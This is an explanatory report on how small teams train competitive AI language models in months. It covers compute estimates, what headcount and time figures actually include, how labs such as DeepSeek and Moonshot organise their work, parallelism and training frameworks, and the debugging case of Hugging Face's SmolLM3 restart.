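# How small teams train competitive AI models in months

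## What is meant by a small team, a short time and a frontier-class model

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, write software or work through long tasks. The strongest models have mostly come from a few companies with hundreds or thousands of technical staff, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2025, a handful of young companies have trained models in months with a few dozen people or fewer, spending a small fraction of what the leaders spend. Arcee AI, a San Francisco startup with about 30 staff, pretrained its largest model in 33 days, as Kate Clark and Sam Schechner reported in Mint. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Mirendil (2026) announced that one researcher had pretrained a coding model from scratch in three and a half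 months. The researcher worked with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves by writing code, running it and reading the results.

Small teams had come fairly close before. In 2024 Reka, a company of about twenty people, released a model that it ranked near the best available. That December the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which was not a small team, released DeepSeek-V3, with well over a hundred contributors. It put the cost of training the model at under $6 million and stated in its technical report that this figure left out earlier research and test runs. Much of the press repeated the figure without mentioning the exclusion. "33 days" and "one researcher" are easy to misread in the same way, so it helps to know what each number covers before judging how impressive it is.

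### From raw text to a served model

Developers start by collecting web pages, code, books and papers. They remove duplicates and junk, and often use an older model to rewrite part of what remains, though they disagree about the rewriting. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of such synthetic text for Arcee's model, Trinity Large, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). The team behind Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* used no synthetic text in pretraining and tried to remove AI-written text from its sources. A token is the unit of text a model processes, such as a short word, a piece of a longer one, or a few digits. Arcee's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, and its English tokens average just under five bytes, or about five letters.

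During pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to the next token at every point in the text. The training program compares these with the token that follows and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token slightly more likely. Repeating this trillions of times produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions badly. Teams usually change the mix of data during training. Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens in three phases, in the ratio 13:4:3, with more code, mathematics and science in the later ones. Microsoft AI treats the last part as a separate stage, called mid-training. It pretrained its model on 30 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 3.55 trillion with the emphasis on science, mathematics and code.

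Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) describes a process in which the model first imitates worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and then goes through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes complete attempts at tasks, an automatic check such as a test suite scores them, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Poolside, which specialises in coding models, uses reinforcement learning only on tasks that the model cannot yet solve reliably, and its post-training corpus spans 409,000 task environments. By contrast, the startup Magic skips the worked examples and starts reinforcement learning directly from the base model, according to its *&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Microsoft AI trained three specialist models, for scientific reasoning, for coding and tool use,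 and for helpfulness and safety, and then merged their abilities into a single model.

Evaluation runs alongside all of this, because a team needs a measure to choose between recipes. Serving, or running the model for its users, comes last and can require a lot of hardware. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists at least 2 terabytes of graphics-chip memory for the uncompressed version of Inkling. Poolside's much smaller Laguna S 2.1 runs on a single desktop-class machine. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone may download the trained parameters, and a company that publishes its weights can leave much of the serving to others.

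### How much computation a model takes

Nearly all the models discussed here are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, whereas a conventional "dense" model uses all of them. Much of the network is divided into sub-networks called experts, and a small router picks a few for each token. In Trinity Large, most layers have 256 experts from which the router picks four, plus one more that runs on every token. As a result, only about 13 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters are active, meaning that they process a given token. The memory a model needs depends on its total parameters, while the amount of arithmetic depends mostly on the active ones.

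The usual estimate of training compute follows from that:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter per token. Two come from the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction and each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The other four come from the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. This pass takes about twice as many operations as the first because the program has to compute how both the parameters and each layer's inputs affect the model's error.

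A hypothetical model with 10 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need C ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²³ FLOP. On 1,000 chips that each sustain 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. The calculation uses only active parameters, so a mixture-of-experts model with 300 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, needs roughly the same arithmetic as a dense model with 10 billion, though it needs far more memory and more traffic between chips.

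For real models the estimate is a little low because it leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. Magic puts this at a minority of the total for its own models and the open ones it studied. By this estimate, Trinity Large took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inkling, with 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens (token count from Willison (2026), in *Inkling*), took about 1.1 × 10²⁵, eight times as much. That is slightly more than the 9.7 × 10²⁴ that Magic calculates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the large Chinese models, so a company with few people can still train on a large scale.

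The formula also covers only one run. In Magic's table of its own models, the largest run of the current generation took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two full-scale runs before it, V3 and V4, took a combined 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three and a half times as much, and the current recipe grew out of what the company learned in those years.

### Three things "competitive" can mean

"Frontier-class" means almost nothing unless the writer specifies which frontier. At least three standards are in use, and a model can meet one while falling well short of another.

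The most modest claim to a frontier-class model is that it matches the best open-weight base models at prediction. Testers measure the model's prediction error, usually in bits per byte, on text that the developer kept out of training. A lower score is better. Magic and Mirendil both base their claims on this measure, which is reasonable because base models react so strongly to the wording of a prompt that ordinary question-and-answer tests are unreliable. The closed laboratories do not publish their base models, so outsiders cannot compare them this way.

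It is not entirely clear which model is best at prediction as of December 2026. Mirendil's comparison ranked Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first and Mirendil-Base second. The comparison covered only seven code repositories (杨, 2026, *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*). *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (DoNews, 2026) notes that K3 had already gone through post-training, which tends to make raw prediction worse, so its real lead over Mirendil-Base is probably larger than the scores suggest. Magic reports that its own unreleased model predicts code, research papers and worked mathematics better than the open base models it tested, but it tested K3's predecessor, Kimi K2. Kimi K3 is therefore the safest answer among models that anyone can download, but how it compares with Magic's model is unknown.

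A harder standard is to match the best open-weight finished models at repairing software, working in a command line and solving competition mathematics. Kimi K3's lead is clearer here. It was well ahead of the other open models in the coding results that Poolside collected in July 2026, and it again ranked first among open models in Magic's mathematics test in September, which included newer versions of its Chinese rivals GLM and Qwen.

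The hardest standard is to match the best closed models, which customers can use but not download. As of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic lead in closed models. They took the top two places in Magic's September test, and both have released stronger models since. None of the small companies claims to have caught up with them. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, described Inkling as "not the strongest overall model available today", in a passage that Willison quotes.

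NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra shows that a model's ranking can depend heavily on the standard used. It was the best of the open base models in Magic's comparison at predicting worked solutions to mathematics problems, but Nemotron 3 came last when Magic tested finished models on competition mathematics. Magic suspects weak post-training. If that is right, a good prediction score is evidence of a base model's potential but much weaker evidence of how well the finished model will perform. This matters for both Magic and Mirendil because most of their published evidence concerns prediction.

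### Where the counting starts

A small team, properly counted, is the one to a few dozen people who work on the model itself. Published figures often give the whole company's staff instead, and neither figure includes outside firms. Headlines cite Arcee's 30 or so employees, for example, but the technical report on Trinity Large names 23 people, 16 at Arcee and seven at Prime Intellect, which managed the chip clusters. The first two people it names, Sirovatka and Jaghouar, work for Prime Intellect. The report also credits the DatologyAI team, which curated all of the pretraining data.

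Mirendil's count of one is narrower still, because it covers only the pretraining of Mirendil-Base. The company's announcement switches from one researcher to "we" when it describes post-training. DoNews puts the staff at about 20, who come from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One founder, Behnam Neyshabur, led an Anthropic team that worked on using AI as a scientific researcher, and the other, Harsh Mehta, built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automated AI research. Kleiner Perkins' *Mirendil Building the System That Builds Systems*, which is an investor's page and not a neutral source, also mentions an early xAI engineer who worked on the Grok models.

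Headcount and budget don't measure that kind of experience, which seems to be very valuable. Someone who has watched large training runs fail elsewhere starts with knowledge that another employer paid for. Thinking Machines Lab also recruited people with such experience. The encyclopedia article *Thinking Machines Lab* reports that the company had about 100 employees in 2026 and that its advisers include Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, and Alec Radford, a former lead researcher there. The one-researcher result is good evidence of what an expert can do with agents and a few million dollars of compute, but much weaker evidence of what anyone else can do.

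Microsoft AI represents a different kind of newcomer in the table, a new laboratory inside a very large company. The compute figures are 6 · N · D for the published sizes, except for Magic's, which the company calculated itself.

| Developer and model | People | Time, and what it covers | Parameters (total / active) | Training compute, FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcee, Trinity Large | About 30 staff, plus two partner firms | 33 days: pretraining only | 400B / 13B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Mint; Sirovatka and colleagues |
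| Mirendil, Mirendil-Base | 1 researcher with agents; about 20 staff | 3.5 months: empty repository to base model | 100B–500B / – | – | Mirendil; DoNews |
| Magic, V5 (unreleased) | "Smallest team", no number given | Late 2024 to September 2026: the whole pretraining effort | – | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Magic |
| Thinking Machines Lab, Inkling | About 100 staff | About 17 months: company launch to release | 975B / 41B | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Thinking Machines Lab; Willison; *Thinking Machines Lab* |
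| Poolside, Laguna S 2.1 | "Small team", no number given | 60 days: start of pretraining to release | 118B / 8B | – | Poolside |
| Microsoft AI, MAI-Thinking-1 | Part of Microsoft | – | 962B / 35B | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | Microsoft AI |

The time column combines periods measured in different ways. Arcee's 33 days began after the company had built a 4.5-billion-parameter model and then two smaller Trinity models, each trained on 10 trillion tokens. Sirovatka and colleagues describe those two as steps that tested the data, architecture and infrastructure for the large one. The large model had false starts because the router was unstable in its first runs. The 33 days also exclude post-training, which came afterwards.

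Poolside's 60 days, from 22 May to 21 July 2026, are a fuller measure because they include post-training and evaluation. But Laguna S 2.1 used the same pretraining data as a smaller model in the same family, and Poolside had released two earlier models on 28 April. It built all of them with an internal platform it calls its Model Factory. Air Street Press' *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1* quotes a talk in which co-founder Eiso Kant said that once such a factory works well, "the big training run is the easy part". The 60 days therefore probably measure how quickly Poolside can produce its next model, and a newcomer without the platform would probably need far longer.

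Small teams can also use outside code and data. Arcee trained with a modified version of TorchTitan, a free training framework. Thinking Machines Lab built Inkling from scratch, but in the final training phase it used data from other companies' open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Mirendil set the strictest rules of the small companies. According to DoNews, it allowed no existing training framework, no inherited code, no purchased or synthetic data and no training on another model's outputs. The researcher and the agents still built on the general-purpose libraries PyTorch and JAX and used popular open-source projects as templates.

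## How small teams divide the work and make decisions

Mirendil's researcher could make the pretraining decisions alone because AI agents did the work that other staff would have done. Most companies still have to divide the job among people, but a very small group can decide how to build the model. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) estimates that a handful of people with enough compute can do the main pretraining work, and that two or three could probably pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and trains some of its own, was describing work on a model with only 3 billion parameters. Dozens of contributors spent a year on BLOOM, an earlier 175-billion-parameter project that Hugging Face launched, though they also had to build the training code, tokenizer and dataset.

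### Why a few people make the final decisions

The choices that go into a pretraining run affect one another. Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model, for instance, increases the memory it needs and the traffic between chips, so the people who design the network have to settle the number with the people who run the cluster. OpenAI faced this with GPT-4.5, which it had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. Chief system architect Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, recalled many streams of work having to come together in a short time. According to a summary by Weights & Biases, which sells tools for tracking training runs, the researchers developed the model's shape and the settings of its optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters) jointly with the infrastructure teams.

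A project at Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, shows that a problem found in one part of the work may need a fix in another. Liu (2026), who spent 100 hours inside the company for the Chinese magazine *Renwu*, describes engineers who set out in May 2023 to let a model read 128,000 tokens at once, when about 4,000 was usual. Their first design would have meant rewriting the training framework while the main model was halfway through training, so the company shelved it. The second worked on small models but made training unstable on the large one. The third passed a standard test of finding one fact in a long text, then did badly at long summaries during supervised fine-tuning, because the examples gave the model too little to learn from. The engineers fixed that by changing the attention mechanism, the part of the network that compares tokens, in the final layers. Separate departments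 might have taken much longer to find this fix, because the problem appeared in post-training but solving it required a change to the architecture.

People whose choices affect one another have to keep talking, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the team. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so eight people make 28 pairs and eighty make 3,160, about 113 times as many. Large organisations reduce this number by splitting into groups. Ten groups of eight, whose leaders also talk to one another, have only 325 pairs (280 inside the groups and 45 between leaders). But this works only if the leaders can pass on everything that matters.

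Nathan Lambert, who led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, thinks that only some of the work can be spread across more people. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, he writes that companies can easily add people to acquire data, build evaluations and connect the model to products. They can also make many product decisions, such as which variants to sell to software developers, without involving the modelling team. But enlarging the group that makes the final architecture and data decisions "seems impossible" to him. Data work falls into both categories because many people can collect and clean data, but someone has to decide how much of each source to include, and more of one means less of another.

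Post-training is somewhat easier to divide because a team can add most improvements as they arrive. Every pretraining improvement has to be ready in time for one of the few large runs a company does each year.

Meta has tried to build a small AI team inside a very large company. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in July 2025 that he wanted "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head", The Stack reported. He later described that group, TBD Lab, as "very flat" and free of deadlines from above, according to Fortune (2025). In October, Meta cut about 600 of the several thousand jobs in its AI division but spared TBD Lab. Chief AI officer Alexandr Wang argued in a memo quoted in Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) that with fewer people, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". In March 2026, Meta set up a separate engineering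 organisation to build what an internal memo called its "data engine".

Fortune (2026) reported that Meta released Muse Spark the following month, after its team had rebuilt the training stack from scratch over nine months. That is quick, but Meta had also hired senior people from outside, including some from OpenAI, and planned to spend about $72 billion on data centres in 2025, so it's hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the small core team.

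### What Lambert recommends

Lambert based his advice on off-the-record conversations with unnamed leaders of frontier laboratories. He argues that the people training the models are the first to learn which capabilities are within reach, so leaders can move resources between areas but should let experiments settle the technical questions. Projects go wrong, he says, when a leader orders the team to adopt a technique that the experiments don't support, or when senior directors delay a release until it meets targets they have set. Lambert concedes that ordering a technique sometimes works, since so many techniques do, but thinks it sets a bad precedent.

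He also wants teams to concentrate on one output at a time, training fewer, more capable models on a fixed schedule rather than a new one for every improvement. Work should not go into the final model just so that someone has contributed, and teams should not push their way in for a share of the credit. This matters more here than in most projects because a component that adds nothing can still interfere with the others. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Lambert later repeated, without vouching for it, a story that laboratories sometimes have to pay off a top researcher to stop complaining about an idea left out of the model.

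He thinks engineers should work closely with researchers, because engineers build tools for the next generation of model and can't know what it will need without asking. He would put a small team in one room, and thinks remote work can hurt. He would keep long-term research in a separate group, since the modelling team has to think about the next model or two. He also warns against judging progress by a single evaluation and against overreacting to failed runs.

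Outsiders can't easily test these claims, and Lambert's sources mostly work at laboratories that are already successful. Still, he credits both DeepSeek and Google with a good version of this culture, though they differ enormously in total staff. If he is right about them, the size of the company matters much less than the size of the group making the final decisions.

### Tülu 3, a project with published numbers

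Lambert's own Tülu 3 project dates from 2024, but few teams have given such a full account of how they spent their time. Ai2 started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and did only the post-training. The work ran from mid-July to 21 November, and Lambert estimates that a team working on nothing else all year would have finished about a month sooner. The project had more than 20 authors, more of them researchers than engineers. They kept 100 to 600 graphics chips (GPUs) busy throughout, or about 0.3 million to 1.9 million GPU-hours.

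| Model size (parameters) | Share of experiments | GPUs per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | About 80% or more | 8 or 32 | Under a day |
| 70 billion | About 19% | 32 or 64 | 2–3 days |
| 405 billion | A handful of runs | 256 | Several days |

The run times are for supervised fine-tuning on roughly a million prompts. Most runs finished within a day, so the team could learn from one before planning the next. It evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, or saved copies of a model, which is nearly eight a day. Some were intermediate copies or competitors' models, but hundreds came from experimental training runs. Scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The team trained many models in the last few weeks.

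Compute was the main bottleneck, according to Interconnects, followed by people willing to keep working through new data experiments. More people exploring ideas could have helped, but someone would then have had to combine their data without making the model worse on other tests. Tülu 3 had about ten target evaluations, while frontier laboratories have hundreds, and Lambert thinks they are far from knowing how best to manage so many.

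Lambert says that two to four focused engineers could now apply the Tülu approach, far fewer than the original 20 authors. But those engineers would be following a published recipe, and he reckons that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. Pretraining may also take fewer resources when a team builds on published work. Hugging Face notes, for example, that Moonshot's Kimi K2 started from the architecture of DeepSeek-V3. Some of a small team's apparent efficiency therefore comes from work that a larger team did earlier and released.

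A small team can still need a large cluster. For post-training alone, Lambert advised companies against attempting state-of-the-art models above 7 billion parameters with fewer than 500 NVIDIA H100 chips.

### How DeepSeek and Moonshot organise themselves

DeepSeek and Moonshot are bigger than the small teams at Arcee or Mirendil, but far more has been published about how they work. Tan reports in *DeepSeek's Secret to Success* that DeepSeek had about 150 employees in early 2025. About a year later it had around 200, more than 100 of them researchers, according to *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an English summary of a Chinese report. Base model architecture, infrastructure and data each have a few dozen people, and the boundaries between these groups are blurred. The research side has only two levels, founder Liang Wenfeng and everyone else. Liang attends every team's meetings, and most weekly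 meetings are open to other teams.

Royle (2026) reports in *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t* that Liang told staff DeepSeek sets no performance targets and that assigned work should take up no more than half of anyone's time. Most employees go home by seven. Liang believes that tired people waste GPU time by making bad decisions.

Researchers have unusual freedom to choose what to explore, but once Liang judges a proposal promising, it gets practically unlimited compute, according to KrASIA. This gives him a great deal of say over the scarcest resource, so calling the structure "flat" can be misleading. The lack of middle managers may be workable because he still chooses between competing ideas.

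Moonshot has a similar arrangement with five people at the centre. Liu found that it employs just over 300 people without departments, titles or formal targets, and that each co-founder deals directly with 40 to 50 of them. Employees approach whoever they need without going through a manager, and they often move between jobs. One engineer said he had to design algorithms, debug the distributed system and curate data at the same time. When some parameters began to behave abnormally during a run, his team immediately switched them to a more precise number format.

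The arrangement has drawbacks. A former employee told Liu that on some mornings you arrive not knowing what to do, and that nobody necessarily tells you whether you are doing well. One colleague counted at least three experienced recruits from large technology companies who failed to settle in. The co-founders are already struggling to keep up with so many people, and most of the employees Liu asked were cautious about whether the arrangement could still work with 3,000.

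Lambert visited Moonshot, Z.ai and several other Chinese laboratories in 2026 and formed a favourable impression. Students make up a large share of the core contributors, and he thought they had less ego than American researchers and were more willing to do unglamorous work. A commenter on Interconnects who works at one of those laboratories objected that rivalry between the laboratories is real and that people may have hidden it from a visitor. Liu's account has the same weakness, though Moonshot neither paid for nor edited it.

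### Whether the organisation explains the speed

Tan argues that China already had the talent to build leading models and needed only the right organisational structure. I think that goes too far, given the chips DeepSeek had.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced NVIDIA chips, according to a passage by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reprinted with Tan's article. Moonshot had only 40 employees when it raised its first $60 million, and Alibaba led a $1 billion round for it in February 2024, according to Surf Wiki. Both companies had far more hardware or money per researcher than an ordinary startup. Throughout his trip, Lambert heard that a shortage of NVIDIA chips was limiting everyone's progress.

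Flat organisation also correlates poorly with speed. Moonshot already had few titles and managers when it was struggling in late 2024. It was spending tens of millions of yuan a month on advertising and still looked clumsy beside its competitors, and one weekly meeting with the co-founders lasted until about 4 a.m. After DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, Moonshot narrowed its focus to the model and recovered. The biggest change was in what people worked on, which supports Lambert's advice to concentrate on one output more than it supports any theory about hierarchy.

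DeepSeek has released models less often than its rivals. Between early 2025 and about March 2026, Z.ai updated its models for coding and agents five times, MiniMax four times and Moonshot three, according to *DeepSeek Before V4*. Optimists had hoped for DeepSeek V4 in mid-February, but the expected date later moved to April. The slower pace is partly deliberate, because Liang also wants researchers to adapt models to Chinese chips and pursue ideas that competitors ignore.

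Experience gained elsewhere is another plausible explanation. Reka's founding team included former Google researchers, and it launched large runs after very few systematic tests. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, Tay calls the team's prior intuition one of the easiest explanations for why this worked. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had spent time at Google Brain and Meta AI, according to ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. But DeepSeek almost never hired experienced people before 2025, and more than 70% of the 172 researchers behind its first three generations of models were under 30. Experience from a large laboratory clearly helps, but a company with enough chips and time can develop that experience in its own staff.

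The argument has a serious problem because it relies only on companies that produced something worth writing about. Journalists rarely profile the management culture of a lab that never released a model, so nobody knows how many flat, focused teams failed. Even Magic, which has published results, had not yet released its current model when it described the model in September 2026.

Reflection AI is a well-funded startup that released its first model late. Two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded it in early 2024, and it raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight models, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch also recorded that Reflection missed its targets for releasing the first one in early 2026. Reflection announced the model, Beam, on 5 October and released the weights on 16 October. CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection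 unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models* reported that Beam has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and that Reflection considers it competitive with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America’s Most Powerful Open-Weight AI* placed it slightly behind the best Chinese models.

Money and experienced founders were therefore not enough to keep Reflection on schedule. A shortage of working chips may have contributed to the delay. Reflection agreed to pay SpaceXAI $150 million a month for compute, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), but the full rate took effect only in July, three months before Beam appeared. Tay's experience at Reka suggests that hardware can easily cause delays. Some rented clusters failed every few hours, and suppliers could deliver months late.

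Reflection missed its own targets, but it wasn't unusually slow for a new laboratory. It released Beam about a year after its October 2025 funding round, while Thinking Machines Lab took roughly 17 months from launch to release. Arcee and Poolside were much faster, but both had earlier models to build on. Mirendil's three and a half months are harder to explain that way, though what its staff had learned at larger laboratories may explain them.

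## The training code and the GPU cluster

Hardware trouble like Reka's is only part of the engineering. Thousands of GPUs have to work on a single calculation for weeks, and a fault in any one can stop the rest. The training code has to divide the model among the GPUs, feed them data in a known order, and save its state often enough that little work is lost after a fault. Small teams usually start from someone else's code and rent the hardware.

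### Splitting a model across GPUs

Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. A common setup needs 16 bytes for every parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient (how strongly, and in which direction, the parameter affects the error), 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the size of Arcee's Trinity Large, that comes to:

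400 × 10⁹ × 16 bytes = 6.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 6.4 terabytes

One NVIDIA B200 GPU has 192 gigabytes of memory, so the model would fill 34 of these GPUs before they stored any intermediate results. Arcee actually needed somewhat less memory because it trained most of the network with Muon, an optimizer that keeps one running average per parameter instead of two.

Large runs combine several ways of dividing the work. In data parallelism, every GPU has a full copy of the model and processes different text. At the end of each step, the GPUs average their gradients so every copy gets the same update. A 400-billion-parameter copy is too big for one GPU, so teams shard it, storing only a slice of the parameters, gradients and running averages on each GPU. Just before a layer runs, the GPUs send one another their slices of it, and afterwards they discard the slices they received.

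Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer across GPUs. With two GPUs, each multiplies the same tokens by its half of a matrix, and then they combine their partial results. They do this in every layer, so the link between them must be very fast. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a few consecutive layers. A group processes a small piece of the batch, sends its output to the next group and starts on another piece. Once the last group has computed the error, the gradients pass through the groups in reverse order.

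Expert parallelism divides the experts in a mixture-of-experts model among GPUs. After the router picks experts for a token, the code sends the token's data to the GPUs that store those experts. The experts process the data, and the code sends the results back. *TorchTitan* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also describes context parallelism, which divides a long text among several GPUs.

These methods put very different loads on the network. Hugging Face measured transfer rates on Amazon's cloud, using machines with eight H100 GPUs each. The all-to-all exchange that expert parallelism needs ran at 344 gigabytes per second inside one machine, 81 between two machines and roughly 45 to 58 in larger groups. Gradient averaging ran at 480 inside one machine and 320 to 350 across three to sixteen machines. It therefore makes sense to keep the exchange between experts inside a machine and use data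 parallelism across machines.

Arcee trained Trinity Large on 2,048 of NVIDIA's newer B300 GPUs. Sirovatka and colleagues used expert parallelism within each eight-GPU machine and sharded each copy of the model over 128 GPUs. The cluster therefore held 16 copies, and each GPU stored about 50 of its copy's 6,400 gigabytes.

### Data order and saved state

The training code also determines which text the model trains on at each step, and a team needs to be able to reproduce that order. Imbue, which trained a 70-billion-parameter model with a small team in 2024, found that its data caused some crashes. For example, a single enormous document could exhaust a machine's memory. *From bare metal to a 70B model* explains that Imbue's data loader always produced the same order, so engineers could trace a crash to a step number and repeat it.

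The order of the training data can affect learning too. Trinity Large's loader originally read each document from start to finish, so one long document could take up too much of several consecutive batches. Before the last phase of the run, the team added a buffer that holds thousands of documents and reads pieces from random ones. Step-to-step variation in the loss (the model's prediction error) fell by a factor of 2.4, though the data mix changed at the same point and may explain some of the drop.

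A checkpoint contains what the code needs to continue a run, chiefly the parameters and the optimizer's averages. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives figures for Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model that the Korean company Upstage trained on B200 GPUs in late 2025. Each checkpoint took up about 1.3 terabytes, or about 13 bytes per parameter. This is close to what the 16-byte estimate implies, because a checkpoint can leave out the gradients and the 2-byte copy of the parameters.

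### Adopting, modifying or writing a framework

A framework is ready-made training code. Hugging Face's comparison shows roughly how much the main open frameworks differ in size.

| Framework | Lines of code (core / total) | Some models trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 93,000 / 269,000 | Kimi K2, Nemotron |
| DeepSpeed | 94,000 / 194,000 | BLOOM, GLM |
| TorchTitan | 7,000 / 9,000 | Trinity Large (modified), Solar Open |
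| Nanotron | 15,000 / 66,000 | StarCoder, SmolLM3 |

Adopting an existing framework saves the most time at the start. The developers of Salamandra, a family of multilingual models, used NVIDIA's NeMo framework. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives effective training times of 36 days for the 2-billion-parameter model and 49 days for the 7-billion-parameter model. Moonshot used Megatron-LM for the far larger Kimi K2. Megatron-LM has 269,000 lines of code, and Hugging Face considers it hard for beginners to extend or debug.

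An existing training framework can work poorly when a team goes beyond what its developers tested. Liang and colleagues tested TorchTitan on Meta's dense Llama models, using up to 512 GPUs. Upstage used it to train a mixture-of-experts model on very new chips, which some of the supporting software did not yet support. When Upstage went from 16 machines to 60, speed fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second (presumably per GPU), and engineers had to change the sharding to restore it. They also sped up training by 13.7% by fixing mismatched number formats in the router, and by 14.5% by removing needless padding in the expert layers. Both faults were in the mixture-of-experts code, which Hugging Face also lists as the less mature part of TorchTitan.

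Arcee modified TorchTitan, which is built on PyTorch, and Hugging Face reports that Thinking Machines Lab built its internal pretraining library from a copy of it. TorchTitan is easy to modify because it keeps the model's definition, the parallelism and the training loop separate, so a team can change one without rewriting the others. It is also only 9,000 lines long, so one engineer can read all of it. But a team that uses it still depends on software that other people keep changing. Early test versions of PyTorch did not fully support Arcee's B300 GPUs, and later ones ran slower, so Arcee had to search through the daily releases for one that worked well. A newer version later made training about 5% faster.

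Writing all of the training code gives a team full control but takes a lot of time and work. The newsletter Smol AI reported in 2024 that Magic had built its training software from scratch, with custom GPU code and no open-source foundations. Magic says its first attempts to scale up pretraining, in late 2024, "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". It had to stabilize the infrastructure and track down bugs before it could work on efficiency. Its full-scale V3 run didn't happen until early 2026, though Magic spent some of that time improving the training recipe. This approach may be getting faster, since AI agents wrote Mirendil's code in a few months.

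The choice of framework also depends on what the team can use. Reka's Yi Tay preferred Google's training software, but the company chose PyTorch because more of the team could use it. For most small teams, modifying a compact framework looks like the best default, because it saves most of the work of writing one and the engineers can still understand what they are running.

### The SmolLM3 restart

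Hugging Face wrote its training code, Nanotron, from scratch, and its account of training SmolLM3 is unusually frank about what can go wrong with a team's own code. The model has only 3 billion parameters, but the team trained it on 11 trillion tokens using 384 GPUs. Training slowed sharply within hours of the launch because the shared storage was running out of room and kept moving parts of the 24-terabyte dataset elsewhere. In response, the team copied the data to every machine.

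The slowdowns continued, and the team could reproduce them on a single machine. They were milder when the team configured a shorter run. Nanotron's data loader was building an index that grew with the number of steps, and in the short test runs the index had never grown large enough to slow training. The team switched to the loader from its previous model, SmolLM2. That loader read each document in sequence, which made the loss noisier, so the team shuffled the data in advance.

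After the relaunch, the loss fell smoothly, but at about 1 trillion tokens SmolLM3 was scoring worse on benchmarks than SmolLM2 had at the same point, even though SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on worse data. The team had already tested its changes to the architecture and data, so it suspected the training code. SmolLM3 needed tensor parallelism across two GPUs, whereas SmolLM2 had fit on one. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without tensor parallelism, keeping everything else the same, and the version with tensor parallelism did worse.

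The cause was the way Nanotron generated the random numbers that fill a model's matrices before training starts. It gave both GPUs in a pair the same seed, the number from which a computer generates a random sequence. The two halves of each split matrix therefore started out correlated, and the model learned less efficiently. The team fixed this with a few lines of code that gave each GPU its own seed. They found the fault within a day of noticing the poor scores, but had to restart the run from the beginning. Resetting and debugging took 46,080 GPU-hours, about a sixth as much as the main run.

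Earlier tests could not have caught this fault because the 3-billion-parameter test models had all used tensor parallelism, so both sides of every comparison contained it. The team noticed it only because it had saved checkpoints from SmolLM2 to compare with. A team without an earlier model might have finished training and blamed the data.

### Getting a cluster that works

Renting GPUs saves a team from building a data centre, but rented clusters vary widely in quality. Reka leased several clusters of hundreds to thousands of GPUs. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, Tay calls this a "hardware lottery", because clusters with identical chips differed enormously and Reka could hardly tell in advance which would be reliable. Some had steady machines but storage so slow that saving a checkpoint timed out. Some suppliers accidentally deleted checkpoints. Reka ended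 up writing its own monitoring tools and installing its own file system.

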